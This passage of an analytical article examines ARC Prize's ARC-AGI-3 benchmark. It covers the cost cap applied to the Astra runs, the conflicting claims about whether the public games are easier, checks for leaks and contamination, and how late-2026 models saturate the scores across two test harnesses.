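The policy also limits each run to $10,000, and according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it shows only systems below that amount. All 12 Astra runs cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. Enforcing the limit would have hidden the result. If every game in a run cost the same, $10,000 would have paid for about 21 of the 55 games in the Standard harness at maximum effort and 32 with the adapter. With the unfinished games counted as failures, the scores would have been around 24% and 57%. Publishing the full runs was the better decision, but applying the limit to only some models is a bias. The foundation should either raise the limit for everyone or publish the rule for exceptions.

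The 12 runs cost about $359,000 at retail prices. For about $217,000, the foundation could have run Astra five times at maximum effort in each harness and shown readers how much its scores vary. The comparison across six effort levels is interesting, but without repeated runs it is hard to tell which differences in score are due to chance.

Since thinking doesn't count as an action, the score doesn't include these costs. Astra's cheapest run cost $315 per game. A human tester cost about $13 per attempted game, plus a $5 bonus for each game solved.

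### Whether the public games are easier

The foundation learned from its earlier benchmarks that keeping test tasks secret isn't enough to protect a benchmark. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 used coloured grids written as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. This suggests its training data contained a lot of ARC material. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore published only 25 games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for the competition. It also deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

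The foundation checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. This works only if it knows which set is harder, and its documents contradict each other on this. The April paper describes the public games as "materially easier". The current policy, without explaining the change, describes them as harder, so models should score higher on the semi-private games. It allows a difference of up to 15 points.

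The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model with both scores from the same harness, fit the paper better. It scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. But with so few games, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the difficulty ranking may also be different for stronger models.

The disagreement affects how to interpret a model scoring higher on the secret games than on the public ones. If the public games are really easier, that result should raise suspicion of a leak. Under the current policy, it looks normal. Comparing the two scores is even less useful at saturation, because a model that gets nearly 100% on both sets shows no gap whether or not it has seen the secret games.

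The paper warns that a developer could gain an advantage even without a leak, by training a model on many artificial games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The foundation can refuse to use a special harness, but it can't inspect the training data of a commercial model. It tries to reduce the risk by mainly testing models from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, since these companies have to make models that work for many customers. This safeguard is rather indirect, because a large company can easily afford to make the extra games.

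### Later models

By late November, several companies had caught up. In ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 has 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.46%. These four are within one and a half games of each other, so ARC-AGI-3 scores can no longer rank the best models. The benchmark still separates weaker models well. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 72.44%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 35.00%, Grok 4.7 10.05% and Claude Haiku 5.5 2.82%.

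The list gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness, despite the promise to label it. Faisal reports some of the Standard scores separately. Claude Fable 5.2 leads there with 81.2%, so its 97.72% presumably comes from the adapter:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

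Fable leads Astra by 10.9 points in the Standard harness and trails it by 2.3 with the adapter. With 55 games and single runs, the standard error of the first gap could be as much as 8 points, so the change of order may be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in Fable's lead over Argon, which is 31.4 points in the Standard harness, more than three standard errors, and practically zero with the adapter.

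The Standard harness therefore still separates the strongest models, but it is less clear what it measures at this level. All three models can learn nearly every game when they keep their reasoning, so the remaining differences probably come largely from how well they play without it. That is worth measuring if an agent will have to rely on its own notes. But the foundation set out to test how efficiently a model learns something new, and for that purpose the harness has much the same problem as a benchmark with broken tests, because part of its headroom comes from the setup.

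The foundation had planned for saturation. It releases a new version roughly once a year, and it stated at launch that a perfect score would not prove a system is AGI. It repeated this after Astra's result, pointing out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 should appear in the first quarter of 2027 and will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.
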